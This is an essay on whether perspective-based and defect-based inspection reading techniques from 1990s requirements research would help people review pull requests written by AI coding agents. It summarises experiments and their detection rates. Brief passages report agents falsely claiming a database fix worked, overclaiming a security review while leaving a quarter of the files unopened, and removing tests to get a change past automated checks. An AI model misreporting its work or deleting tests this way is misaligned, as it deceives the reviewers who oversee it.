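# Whether inspection reading techniques transfer to reviewing agent-written pull requests

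## Inspection reading techniques and agent-written pull requests

A software inspection is a planned examination of code or a software document in which readers look for defects. A reading technique is a procedure for what each reader looks at, in what order, and what they do with it. In the 1990s, software engineering researchers designed and tested several such techniques, at first mainly for requirements documents, which describe what a planned system must do. Two of them, perspective-based reading and defect-based reading, give each reader a narrow job and steps for doing it.

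Many of the code changes that people review today come from AI agents. An agent is an AI system that takes a software task, edits files and runs commands by itself. It usually submits the result as a pull request, which is a proposed code change with a description that somebody reviews before the project accepts it. Nobody designed the old reading techniques for such changes. Whether they would still help a reviewer, especially to notice what an agent left out, depends on what a reader does when using them and on what an agent submits.

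### Inspection

Formal inspection began at IBM. Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, divided it into five operations. The team gets an overview, each member studies the material alone, and the team then meets solely to find errors. Afterwards, the designer or coder reworks the material, and a moderator checks that every problem has been fixed. Fagan considered four people a good team size: the moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. At the meeting, one of them, usually the coder, paraphrases the design aloud, covering every branch of the logic at least once. The moderator notes each error and the team moves on, because Fagan did not want it to look for solutions during the meeting.

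Fagan defined an error as any condition that makes a program malfunction or keeps it from producing its expected or previously specified results. An inspector therefore needs to know what results were specified, or at least expected, and Fagan wanted the specifications and higher-level design documents at the meeting. This section uses *reference* to mean any statement of the intended behaviour that a reviewer compares the work with. For Fagan's teams, the reference was a set of written documents.

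Fagan also gave inspection its measure of effectiveness, the percentage of the errors already in the product that an inspection finds. In a real project, nobody knows the total number of errors until much later, if ever. Experimenters therefore plant defects in a document and measure the detection rate, which is the share of those defects that a reader or a team finds.

*Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) describes how design reviews could fail. Reviewers received a huge pile of design documents, read what they could and sat through a presentation. No one was responsible for any particular part, and a reviewer who had only a vague idea of the job could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing. In a US Naval Research Laboratory project to redevelop the flight software of the Navy's A-7E aircraft, Parnas and Weiss replaced the one large review with several small ones, each with its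 own purpose, kind of expert and questionnaire.

Parnas and Weiss worded their questions carefully. They asked reviewers "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" rather than whether such assumptions existed, because anyone can say yes to that without having read or thought about the document. Some questions also asked the reviewer to write a program that would use the design. Parnas and Weiss held that using a document is often the best way to find its problems, and perspective-based reading is based on much the same idea.

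### From ad hoc reading to scenarios

Fagan's rules mostly govern the team. Individual reading got less attention, though it may matter more. In *Application of the perspective-based reading technique in the nuclear I&C context*, a survey from the Finnish research centre VTT, Lahtinen (2012) concludes from several studies that finding defects is more an individual activity than a group one.

In ad hoc reading, the inspector is given no procedure and relies on skill and experience. This is the most common way to inspect, according to Lahtinen, and presumably most people who routinely review code read this way too.

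Checklist-based reading gives the inspector a list of questions, usually the same list for everyone. Fagan's lists included questions such as whether all constants are defined and whether each branch goes to the right place. A checklist is built from the findings of earlier inspections, which limits it to defects that someone has already met or imagined. Lahtinen adds that the lists tend to be long and generic, and that they typically come without instructions for finding the answers. An inspector may not know whether to read the document once and then answer everything, or reread it for each question.

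Scenario-based reading gives each inspector a different, narrower job and a written procedure for doing it. This procedure is called a "scenario", though it isn't a story about somebody using the software. In perspective-based reading, a scenario is typically a few pages long. It introduces what the reader should care about, then gives instructions for working through the document, with questions to answer along the way. The hope, which experiments have tested, is that inspectors who look for different things will find fewer of the same defects, so the team as a whole will cover more of the document.

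### Perspective-based reading

In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues (1996) described the technique and tested it on professional developers who worked for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They began with the people who will later depend on a requirements document: a designer who will turn it into a design, a tester who will check the finished system against it, and a user who will use that system.

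The reader takes one of these roles and keeps to it, then makes a rough version of what a person in that role would produce from the document. The tester writes test cases, the designer draws up a high-level design, and the user drafts a user's manual. While doing this, the reader answers a set of questions. If the reader cannot continue, or could continue in two different ways, the document probably has a defect, and the reader writes it down.

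The tester's procedure shows how this goes. For each requirement the reader makes up one or more tests that would establish whether the finished system satisfies it, and meanwhile asks:

1. Is there enough information to tell what to test and what would count as passing, and do reasonable test cases follow from it?
2. Would another requirement lead to a similar test with a contradictory result?
3. Is it certain that the test will give the right value, in the right units?
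4. Could a programmer read this requirement in another way, and would the test then have to change?
5. Does the requirement make sense, given the general description and what the reader knows about the application?

One of the documents in the NASA experiment described an automated teller machine. Suppose it contained the invented requirement "The machine keeps the card after repeated wrong PINs." Someone who reads for sense will probably not notice a problem. A tester has to enter a specific number of wrong PINs, and the requirement doesn't give one, which falls under question 1. The tester may also wonder whether three wrong PINs on three different days count as repeated. Two programmers could easily decide that differently, so it falls under question 4. A designer needs somewhere to store the count and has to decide what resets it. The person who drafts the manual can't tell customers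 what to do once the machine has kept their card, because the requirement doesn't cover it.

The defects in the invented line are all omissions, and readers find them because they need the missing details to build their product. This is the main reason to think that perspective-based reading could help reviewers find an agent's omissions.

The roles can vary. In the general recipe of Basili and colleagues, the reader builds a model of the product and then answers questions that come from analysing the model with a particular emphasis. The choice of model and questions can depend on the kind of document and on the organisation's past problems and goals. Lahtinen wrote seven scenarios for requirements documents in nuclear power plants, including one for a maintainer because a plant runs for about sixty years and its systems need repair and replacement in that time. Building the models takes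 effort, though the project may be able to use the draft tests or draft design later.

### Defect-based reading

Defect-based reading, which Porter and Votta introduced in 1994 according to Lahtinen, came slightly before perspective-based reading. It divides the work by class of defect rather than by role. Its first users read requirements written in SCR, a formal notation for systems that control a process by reacting to events. The technique's designers sorted the questions on an existing checklist into three scenarios, one per reader.

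The reader with the data type scenario looks for inconsistencies between the kinds of data that different parts of the document describe. This reader must identify all the data objects and then check, for instance, that every object in the overview also appears in the external interfaces section. The reader with the incorrect functionality scenario identifies all the events the document specifies and checks whether each specification matches the event's intended meaning.

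The remaining scenario covers missing or ambiguous functionality, and it bears most directly on omissions. The reader first identifies the precision, response time and similar properties that each functional requirement calls for, then checks whether any are missing, for example by asking whether all the required precisions are indicated. For the line about the cash machine, this reader would ask how soon the machine must take the card and would find that no time is given.

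This reader works from a list of properties, whereas a perspective-based reader drafts a test or manual. The difference probably affects what each can find. If the list names precision and response time, a patient reader will find every requirement that lacks one of them. The reader will not be prompted to ask how a customer gets the card back, unless whoever wrote the list thought of questions like that. A reader who drafts a manual may well think of that question without help, but may also miss a dull omission that a list would have caught.

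### Omission, commission and the diff

An omission is a defect in which something needed is absent, and a commission is one in which something present is wrong. The distinction is as old as formal inspection. Fagan had moderators record each error as missing, wrong or extra, and the sample checklist for design logic has fourteen questions under "missing", four under "wrong" and one under "extra". The same article reports a similar pattern in a COBOL program that two programmers wrote at the insurer Aetna in 1975, where most of the logic errors found by the design inspection were missing pieces.

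A reviewer of a pull request mostly looks at a diff, which shows the lines that a change adds and removes. If an added line multiplies where it should divide, the reviewer may overlook the mistake but can in principle find it by reading carefully. If the change omits a necessary check, no line in the diff contains the mistake. The surrounding code looks the same as code that never needed the check, so even a careful reading of the diff alone gives the reviewer no reason to stop there.

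To find an omission, a reviewer has to compare the change with something else that contains what is missing. Parnas and Weiss based their reviews on the principle that engineers need redundant information to check for errors, so they had designers write the assumptions behind each module in a separate list. One function in the A-7E software reported whether the system was in a given mode, and the list for its module included the assumption that mode changes are instantaneous. If the designers had left that assumption out, a reviewer comparing the list with the function should have asked what the function returns halfway through a change, which a reviewer with only the function might never have thought to ask.

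A reviewer may also need to check a change against the rest of the project. The change may fail to use a function that already exists, or fail to update a file that depends on what it altered, and the diff does not show files that the change leaves alone. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) gives an example from a project called Phoenix. An agent had changed the documentation for a function, and a reviewer pointed out that people more commonly use another version of it, which already existed in a file outside the pull request. Such comments seem fairly rare. Farrag found that 6.5 per cent of 92,042 inline review comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change.

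The true share is likely higher, since Farrag's automatic count misses many references. The count also doesn't directly measure how often reviewers notice omissions, because a reviewer can ask for a missing check without naming existing code. Still, the figure is consistent with reviewers attending mostly to the lines in view. Farrag found no robust difference between agents' and people's pull requests in how comments that name existing code vary with project size, so the pattern seems to come from reviewing diffs in general.

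### How an agent's pull request comes about

*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent as a large language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running the tests. Other software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model. The loop continues until the task is judged complete, usually by the model itself.

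GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code, offers an agent of this kind called Copilot cloud agent. A person starts it by typing a prompt or assigning it an issue, which is an entry in a project's list of bugs and feature requests. Each sample prompt in GitHub's instructions is a single sentence, such as "Create a Rust CLI for converting CSV spreadsheets to Markdown". An agent that starts from an issue also receives the issue's description and existing comments. It does not see comments added to the issue afterwards, so it will miss any new requirements in them.

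The agent then works alone in its own temporary development environment, where it can explore the code, make changes, and run tests and linters (programs that check code for style and simple mistakes), according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. A session can last at most 59 minutes, and each task leads to a single pull request. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, when work starts from an issue, the agent opens a draft pull request, adds changes and writes status messages in the description as it goes, then posts a notice that it has finished and requests a review. In the last stage of the workflow in VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development*, the reviewer can ask for modifications and the agent responds to them.

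Besides the diff and the description, an agent-written pull request usually comes with a work report, the agent's own account of what it did and checked. This report may be in the description or in a separate message. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action an agent takes, so the report often becomes the main account of what changed and what the agent established.

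In one documented session, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to set up the tables and said these ensured the tables would exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user challenged it, the agent reexamined its routine and found that it discarded every command it was supposed to run, because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, but its claim that the change solved the problem was false, and only the user's check revealed this.

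GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* (2026) warns reviewers about agent code that "looks complete", which it calls a dangerous way to fail. According to the guide, this happens because agents lack the reviewer's knowledge of the team's past incidents and of operational constraints that nobody recorded in the repository. The guide reports that agents already take part in more than one in five code reviews on the site. That figure covers only automated reviewing, and the pull requests themselves are increasing faster than people can review them.

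### A constructed example

In this hypothetical case, a small company runs a web application that businesses use to write and send invoices. Someone on the team gives an agent the prompt "Let users export their invoices as CSV." CSV (comma-separated values) is a plain-text format for tables that any spreadsheet program can open.

The agent opens a pull request. The diff adds an endpoint (a server address that returns the CSV file when a browser requests it), a button on the invoices page that calls the endpoint, and one test. The test sets up a user with two invoices, requests the file and checks that both invoices are in it. It passes. The work report reads: "Users can now export their invoices as CSV. Added the export endpoint and a button on the invoices page. All tests pass."

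If every added line does what it appears to do, a reviewer who reads the diff will find the endpoint and the button, can run the test, and will have confirmed nearly everything in the report. The remaining claim, "can now export", is broad but rests on only two invoices. The prompt surely implies requirements that nobody has written down, so the diff, the description and the report won't show which of them the agent failed to meet.

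*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reviewed a web application for security and listed the areas it had covered, but didn't mention that it had left 25 of the 100 files unopened.

A reviewer reading the invoice change as the tester of Basili and colleagues would begin by making up a test for the first requirement. But the requirements documents in their experiment were 16 to 27 pages long, and the invoice change comes with only a seven-word sentence. The readers in the experiment also looked for defects in the requirements themselves, while this reviewer has to judge code and would need the requirements as a reference.

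The older methods also assumed that the author was a person who could come to a meeting. Fagan's coder met with the team and explained the logic, and Parnas and Weiss had designers and reviewers discuss the answers until both understood the issues. An agent will respond to a comment, but it took no part in the team's decision about what an invoice is for. The person who knows most about what the export should do may be whoever typed the prompt, and Copilot sends the review request to that same person. The older techniques assumed a written requirements document and human authors. Both may be missing here, so it is unclear how much of a technique such a reviewer can still use.

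## The arguments for and against transfer

Nobody seems to have published an argument about whether perspective-based or defect-based reading would help people review agents' pull requests. Most of the arguments are therefore extrapolated from older texts about requirements documents and C code. Some recent writers on agents have made points that support one side or the other, but they were writing about code review in general.

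A team could give reviewers of agent-written pull requests the tester's scenario that Basili and colleagues wrote for requirements documents, or it could use the same method to write a new scenario for these pull requests. Some of the objections to transfer rule out reusing the old scenario but barely apply to writing a new one.

### Whether the author matters

The best argument for transfer probably comes from perspective-based reading, which gives each reader something to build and a duty that the other readers do not have. If these two features explain why readers find more defects, it should not matter who wrote the material. The tester's procedure does not refer to the author's habits or training, and a reader can write a test for an agent's work just as well as for a colleague's.

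Anyone can confirm the part about the procedure by reading it, but it is harder to establish that the gain comes from these two features. Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, pointed out that most experiments had compared a generic checklist with a set of specific scenarios. The scenario readers had narrower duties and also had to build things, so nobody could tell which had helped. When Lanubile and Calefato compared scenarios with checklists that had the same narrow focus, they found no evidence that this active guidance made a difference, although a preliminary study by Denger, Ciolkowski and Lanubile (2004) had tentatively suggested that it did. The value of distinct duties is uncertain too. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, found no significant difference between the defects that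 users, testers and designers detected.

A pull request may have only one reviewer, who can build something but has nobody to share the duties with. The reviewer could take all the roles in turn, but one of the NASA developers who tried perspective-based reading liked having a single role because "I get confused trying to wear all the hats". A lone reviewer would depend mostly on the benefit of building, which Lanubile and Calefato failed to find.

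### What building brings to light

Lahtinen expects inspectors who produce something from a document to understand the system better, and so to find difficult defects as well as superficial ones. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999) wrote scenarios for inspecting C code at the German company Bosch Telecom. In *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, they add that the instructions break a large document into parts and keep the inspector from passively scanning it. Writing about agents, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) makes a related argument that looking over every line has never been the most effective way to validate a change.

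Suppose the reviewer of the invoice export drafts a help page for it. After writing "Click Export to download your invoices", the reviewer has to tell customers what the file contains, and so needs to know whether it includes drafts and cancelled invoices. Some employees may see only some of the company's invoices, so the reviewer also needs to know whether the export respects that limit. A reviewer who only read the diff could find every added line correct without asking any of these questions.

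The argument is weaker for code. A missing detail in a requirements document stops the person who tries to build from it, but a program does something in every case, even one nobody thought about. A reviewer who wonders about drafts while writing the help page can run the export, see the drafts in the file, write "The file includes your drafts" and carry on. The help page is then accurate, but the omission is still in the code. To catch it, the reviewer has to suspect that customers don't want drafts in the file they send to their accountant.

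A reviewer could partly avoid this trap by drafting the help page from the prompt before opening the diff, because they would then have to stop at missing details, as they do in a requirements inspection. This follows from how the technique works, but only a trial could show whether reviewers would then judge the code's behaviour well.

It also matters who writes the tests. In the tester's scenario, somebody other than the author makes them up. GitHub gives reviewers similar advice, to require a new test that fails on the behaviour before the change, but there the agent writes the test. Any test of the invoice endpoint would meet that requirement, since the endpoint did not exist in the old code. An agent that never considered drafts will presumably leave them out of its test.

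### Tailoring

Basili and colleagues set six goals for any reading technique:

1. It should fit a particular kind of document and the notation of that document, such as requirements in English.
2. People should be able to tailor it to the project and its environment.
3. It should be detailed enough to give the reader a well-defined process that others can repeat.
4. It should be specific, so that each reader has a particular purpose and a procedure that supports it.
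5. It should be focused, so that one technique covers part of the document and several together cover all of it.
6. Researchers should study it empirically to determine whether and when it is most effective.

People who favour transfer can argue that reading techniques are meant to be tailored, and Lahtinen's scenarios for nuclear power plants show how far tailoring can go. Lahtinen followed a five-step method that Laitenberger and Atkinson published in 1999. The scenario writer identifies the relevant documents, the people who will use the material under inspection, and the information each of them needs. The writer then drafts instructions for extracting that information and questions that a reader can answer with it.

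Lahtinen's example was a generic requirements specification for upgrading the system that moves a reactor's control rods. The designer, tester and user roles came from earlier work on requirements documents. The other four were based on features peculiar to nuclear plants, such as the regulator who must approve the requirements and the chains of contractors who do the work.

| Reader | What the reader makes | What the reader looks for |
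|---|---|---|
| Designer | A high-level design with a data flow diagram | Missing information and unstated design constraints |
| Tester | Test cases with inputs and expected outputs | Vague requirements |
| User or operator | The most common and most critical use cases | Gaps in the functions, and operator mistakes that endanger safety |
| Maintainer | A data flow diagram, with the reason for each function | Obstacles to repair and modification |
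| Verifier | Negative requirements (what the system must not do) and a fault tree, which shows how failures combine | Unusual cases, and single events that could make the system fail |
| Regulator | A diagram of components and a list of the standards cited | Neglect of safety rules and gaps in the references |
| Contractor | A list of the nuclear knowledge behind each requirement, with alternative readings | Requirements that an outsider could misread |

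Some of these roles suit the invoice export surprisingly well. A verifier would write "The export must not contain another company's invoices" and then look for the code that enforces this. The contractor's scenario may be even more useful, though Lahtinen considered it one-sided and perhaps not important at all. Like the contractor, an agent works from somebody else's requirements without knowing what insiders take for granted.

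The nuclear scenarios are limited evidence for transfer. Lahtinen applied the technique in a new industry but to the same kind of document, and cautioned that documents from other stages of development would need different scenarios. Lahtinen also left testing the seven scenarios in a real case to future research, so they show that an engineer can write tailored scenarios, but not that using them helps anyone find more defects.

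Current guides to reviewing agents' code include questions that fit particular reviewer roles. GitHub advises reviewers to check whether a change weakens the project's automated tests, search for existing equivalents of each new helper function, and follow the most critical path from input to output. A maintainer would ask about duplicate helpers, and a tester would follow the path. Real Python, a site for Python programmers, advises reviewers to look for mistakes that agents often make and confirm each one by running the code, which is close to defect-based reading with new classes of defect. *SCOPE*, Greiler's model for overseeing agents' changes, separates the developer's own review from an independent one in which other team members bring a different perspective.

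People who review agents' code have arrived at questions similar to those in inspection reading techniques, perhaps because the questions are sensible. This mildly supports transfer. But GitHub gives no measurements of whether its review procedure helps, and reviewers who follow it ask questions without drafting a manual or a design.

### Fit to the document

Opponents of transfer can cite the same list of goals. Basili and colleagues wanted a technique to fit the document and its notation, and a pull request is very different from a requirements document. The reviewer reads fragments of code marked as added or removed, along with the agent's description of them.

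Even a smaller mismatch seems to have caused trouble when the NASA developers read two sets of requirements documents, one general, including the document about the cash machine, and one about flight dynamics. With the flight documents, the three roles overlapped more in what they found, and several readers were tempted to return to their usual way of reading. Basili and colleagues thought closer tailoring would have given better results. A diff is surely less like either set of documents than the two sets are like each other.

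This is a good argument against copying the old scenarios, but it does not rule out new ones. According to the University of Maryland's *Reading Techniques for Fault Detection*, each *family* of techniques belongs to one kind of document and notation, and people can tailor the techniques within it to their project. By that account, diffs need their own family. Laitenberger and colleagues did something similar when they wrote two new scenarios for C code, one for a code analyst and one for a tester. Empirical study is also one of the designers' goals for these techniques, so by their standard a family for agents' diffs would be unfinished until somebody had tested it.

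### Faults in a specification and departures from one

The objection that I would take most seriously concerns the reader's task.

Perspective-based reading began as a technique for inspecting requirements, where the inspector judges whether the specification is any good. A code reviewer normally takes the specification as given and checks whether the code departs from it.

If the invoicing company had a written rule that exports contain only issued invoices, a reviewer could catch code that exports drafts by comparing it with the rule. Without the rule, the same code doesn't contradict anything in writing, and the fault lies in the prompt.

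Laitenberger and colleagues note that inspectors cannot check requirements against an earlier specification. Code inspectors can check code against its specification, and both Bosch scenarios depend on this comparison. The code analyst works out what each function does, writes that down and compares it with the specification. The tester makes up test cases, works through the code by hand with those inputs, and compares the results with the specification. Without a specification, neither reader can make the comparison.

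Other older work shows the same need. After their pilot study, Basili and colleagues decided that the general description in each requirements document should be "absolutely correct", so that readers had some basis for their decisions. Basili's *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies* (1997) suggests that a project that expects many omissions might emphasise traceability reading in its design inspections and make sure it has a traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement to the parts of the design that fulfil it. The matrix for the invoice export would have one row.

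But the objection is somewhat weaker when the prompt is this short. Most of what the agent left out is also missing from the prompt, and perspective-based reading is meant to find what is missing from a requirement. However, a requirements inspector can report the gap and leave the author to fill it, while the reviewer of a pull request has to find out what the export should do with drafts and then check whether the code does it. The original technique helps the reviewer notice the question but gives hardly any help in answering it.

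The reference can also come from outside the task. Lahtinen's regulator compares the requirements with Finnish safety guides, which exist independently of any one project. A software team may have its own standing rules, for example about privacy. How often reviewers can find an adequate reference is an empirical question.

### A record of people's mistakes

Scenarios are partly based on past defects. Laitenberger and colleagues recommend using the distribution of past defects to write the questions, because it shows which problems are typical of an organisation. The designers of defect-based reading took their questions from an existing checklist. People made those past defects, and an agent may omit different things. A scenario's questions could therefore miss new types of defect, as a checklist's can.

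The objection applies more to defect-based reading, which consists largely of such questions. A reader who checks each requirement for precision and response time isn't prompted to look for deleted tests, although GitHub warns that some agents remove tests to get a change past the automated checks. An instruction to make up a test for every requirement doesn't depend on any record of past defects.

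A team could also record its agents' defects and write new questions from them. Basili and colleagues suggested choosing readers by the errors a project expects. For example, if a project tended towards omissions and readers in the user's role found them best, the team could include more of those readers. To do this for agents, a team would need to know what the agents tend to omit and which role notices it. The record might also go out of date quickly, since a new model may not make the same mistakes as the one it replaces. Nobody can determine from the design of the techniques how far agents' omissions differ from people's.

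### Hours and readers

In the pilot study by Basili and colleagues, all but one of the developers finished each document within two hours, which became the proposed limit. With one reader in each of the three roles, a document could take six hours of reading, plus training. Lahtinen's full set of scenarios needs at least seven people, which Lahtinen thought was a lot and advised against. Under GitHub's schedule, one person reviews an agent's pull request in ten minutes, so six hours would be enough for 36 pull requests.

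The history of inspection gives opponents of transfer some support. In *Party of One for Code Review!*, the programmer Kent Beck writes of Fagan's formal inspections, "Hardly anyone actually did it. Too much work." *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how lighter review replaced inspection from the 1990s, as open-source contributors who lived far apart exchanged comments by email and agile teams wanted less ceremony. Agents have added to the pressure for lighter review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that many agent-written pull requests receive no review, and that people who do get involved often steer the agent instead of independently reviewing its code. Proposing three readers for each of these pull requests therefore seems optimistic.

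The comparison with GitHub's ten minutes is somewhat unfair, because the NASA developers were reading much longer material. Drafting a few tests for the invoice export might take 15 minutes. The design requires several readers, because each role covers only part of the material, but it does not require hours.

The case for transfer also depends on how a team measures reviewing time. Laitenberger and colleagues expected perspective-based readers to spend at least as long as checklist readers, but less time per defect because they would find more defects. A team with a long queue may care more about time per pull request. If most of its small changes contain no serious defect, even the time per defect could be high. The team could reserve perspective-based reading for risky changes. It could also borrow from usage-based reading, another technique in Lahtinen's survey, in which inspectors work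 from a ranked list of the ways people will use the system and can give the important ones more time.

Some people would avoid the effort of inspection in other ways. Kamalı and colleagues want reviewers to become supervisors of agents, and Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that human review is no longer necessary.

### Keeping the method and discarding the scenarios

One compromise is to keep the method of deriving scenarios but discard the old scenarios. Nobody appears to have proposed this for agent-written pull requests, but it is close to what the techniques' designers recommended. Laitenberger and colleagues offered their Bosch scenarios as a starting point for others to tailor.

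For the invoice export, the relevant documents would be the prompt, the diff, the work report and perhaps the company's rules about customer data. The people who depend on the change would include the customer who downloads the file and the developer who later adds a column to it. Someone would ask them what they need to know, then write instructions and questions based on their answers.

This answers the objection about fit and, if the team has a record of its agents' defects, the one about people's mistakes. It does not supply a missing specification. The method begins by identifying documents that describe the product, and for the export there may be only seven words. It also doesn't reduce the number of readers by itself, and somebody has to spend time writing the scenarios.

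Another weakness of the compromise is that it is hard to prove wrong. Whenever a scenario fails, its defenders can blame poor tailoring, much as Basili and colleagues did with the flight documents. They may well have been right, but a fair trial would require fixing the scenarios beforehand and accepting the result.

Even so, the compromise seems the most defensible of the three positions, because the older texts support it directly and two of the four objections apply mainly to the scenarios it discards. It is unclear whether the compromise would help a reviewer. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that researchers still know little about how individual reviewers assess agents' changes.

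### Where the positions part

The disagreement comes down to five points of fact:

1. **How much the techniques helped on requirements documents.** These were the documents they best fitted. If the gain there was small or unreliable, there is little to transfer.
2. **Whether the gain held up on code, especially on small changes.** The Bosch scenarios are the obvious place to look, though their readers had a specification.
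3. **What a reviewer can use as a reference when the task was a short prompt.** If reviewers can usually reconstruct the intended behaviour, the objection about missing specifications becomes one about cost.
4. **How agents' omissions differ from people's.** The more alike they are, the more of the old questions a team can keep.
5. **Who should do the reading.** If people lack the time, reviewing agents might take the roles instead, but *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the benefits of structured inspection extend to review by AI.

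## Results on requirements documents

The first experiments on requirements documents came out strongly in favour of the reading techniques. Several later ones did not.

### Defect-based reading

Porter, Votta and Basili published the first experiment on defect-based reading in 1995. They ran it twice, each time with 24 graduate students in teams of three. Every team inspected two specifications, one for a steam plant's water level monitor and one for a car's cruise control. The experimenters planted no faults and counted only those they found themselves, 42 in the first document and 26 in the second.

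Each team used one of three reading methods. Ad hoc readers got a list of fault types and no other help. Checklist readers got detailed questions under those types. Each member of a scenario team used a different one of the three defect-based scenarios. Everyone read alone for up to two hours, and then each team met to compile its list of faults.

Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company. These are the average detection rates of the teams:

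| Readers and document | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

The scenario teams did best in every row. Porter and Votta summarise this as a rise from 35 to 51 per cent for the students and from 21 to 38 per cent for the professionals. The students' relative improvement is 46 per cent, more than the 35 per cent Basili and colleagues cite for the same experiment.

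The lower figure in each pair averages the ad hoc and checklist teams, and the professionals did especially badly with the checklist. Their ad hoc teams found about 26 per cent of the faults, so the gain over ad hoc reading was closer to 12 points than to 17. Each figure for the professionals comes from only two teams. On the water level document, one scenario team found 31 per cent of the faults and the other found 55.

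Porter and Votta worried that people who had learned a scenario would carry its habits back into ad hoc reading, so teams that started with scenarios had to use them for both documents. They acknowledge this as another weakness, because they could not tell whether those teams were simply better.

The experimenters counted four kinds of omission: functions, performance requirements, details of the environment, and details of an interface. According to a summary by Regnell and colleagues, students who used scenarios did better than other readers on the faults their scenarios targeted and about as well on the rest. The second result is a little surprising, because Porter and Votta estimated that the three scenarios together addressed only about half the faults that the checklist covered.

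The scenario for missing or ambiguous functionality is the most interesting one for reviewers of agents' work. Porter and Votta did not report the professionals' results by class of fault, but they published the results of one student team that used all three scenarios on the water level document. The reader with the missing functionality scenario found 18 of the 42 faults, while the other two found 9 and 6. The same three people had each found between 4 and 7 faults when reading the cruise control document ad hoc, so the first reader probably wasn't just far better than the others. This is only one team, though, and the 18 faults may be of any class.

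### Perspective-based reading at NASA

Basili and colleagues ran their experiment on perspective-based reading twice, with 12 developers in a 1994 pilot and 14 in the main run in 1995. They planted 27 defects in a general document about a parking garage, 29 in the one about the cash machine, and 15 in each of two documents about flight dynamics. On the first day, every developer read one general document and one flight document with NASA's usual technique. On the second day, each learned one of the three roles and read the other two documents in that role.

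The usual technique was somewhat like a checklist and not entirely ad hoc, because NASA's readers looked for a set of typical concerns that the agency had built up over the years.

Basili and colleagues simulated teams, without meetings, by pooling the defects that three developers had found separately and counting each defect once. A perspective-based team had one reader from each role, while a team using the usual technique had any three readers. They averaged the results over all possible teams. Porter and Votta's results suggest that leaving out meetings makes little difference. In the real meetings they studied, teams noticed 4 to 5 per cent of the faults for the first time but dropped about 7 per cent that a member had already found.

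| Run and documents | One reader, usual | One reader, perspective-based | Team, usual | Team, perspective-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, general | 20.6% | 24.9% | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| 1994, flight | 13.6% | 13.4% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| 1995, general | 24.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| 1995, flight | 47.2% | 51.2% | 79.3% | 85.3% |

To test the team results, Basili and colleagues shuffled the readers between the two halves of the experiment in every possible way and recalculated the advantage of perspective-based reading each time. If the technique made no difference, the actual arrangement could rank anywhere. It ranked second out of 3,003 for the general documents in 1995 and 67th out of 1,716 for the flight documents, both within the top 5 per cent. The pilot results were less convincing, at 61st and 401st out of 924. Among the results for individual readers, only the one for the general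 documents in 1995 was statistically significant.

A gain of 14 points for a team of professionals is large and is the best single result for perspective-based reading in this literature. However, the study's design does not rule out another explanation.

### Practice and fatigue

All the developers used their usual technique first and perspective-based reading second. Basili and colleagues chose this order because they doubted that people could learn a role and then read as if they hadn't. They also had no control group, because they wanted every volunteer to get the training. Any improvement from practice therefore looks like an improvement from the technique. The developers got no feedback on their first day's reading, which should have limited what they learned, but a day of looking for planted defects may well have made them better at it.

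On the first day the developers read the flight document before the general one, and on the second day they reversed the order. If people read worse when tired, this would inflate the gain on the general documents and shrink the gain on the flight documents. The results in the table fit that pattern, and Basili and colleagues thought fatigue was a plausible explanation.

In 2015, the blog *The Shape of Code* published a reanalysis of the original data, which an experimenter had supplied. Its regression accounted for the same person reading several documents. The type of document and its position in the day's reading order predicted how many defects a reader found, but perspective-based reading made no noticeable difference.

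This is hard to reconcile with the published averages, though it would be damaging if it held up. Let T be the gain from the first day to the second, whatever its cause, and let P be the advantage of whichever document people read first on a given day. The measured gain is then T + P for the general documents and T − P for the flight documents. In the 1995 main run, those gains were 7.5 and 4.0 points, so T is 5.75 and P is 1.75. In the pilot they were 4.3 and −0.2, so T and P are both about 2. On this calculation, position mattered less than the change of technique in the main run and about as much in the pilot. The blog post gives no effect sizes, so the source of the disagreement is unclear. The post also covers only individual readers.

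The reanalysis is therefore weak evidence against the technique. Practice is a more serious problem, because T includes whatever the developers learned on the first day. Nobody can separate the effect of practice from that of the technique with these data, because no one used the usual technique on the second day.

Some features of the experiment probably worked against perspective-based reading. In 1995 the experimenters assigned roles at random, although in a real inspection a tester would normally read as a tester. Developers, especially the more experienced ones, were also tempted to return to their usual way of reading, and this would also have worked against the technique.

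### Why overlap matters

The argument for giving readers different roles concerns how many defects a team finds, which depends heavily on how much its members' findings overlap. Suppose that each of three readers finds 30 out of 100 defects. The team finds 30 if they all find the same ones, and 90 if no two readers find the same defect. If they find defects independently, the probability that all three miss a given defect is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, so the team finds about 66.

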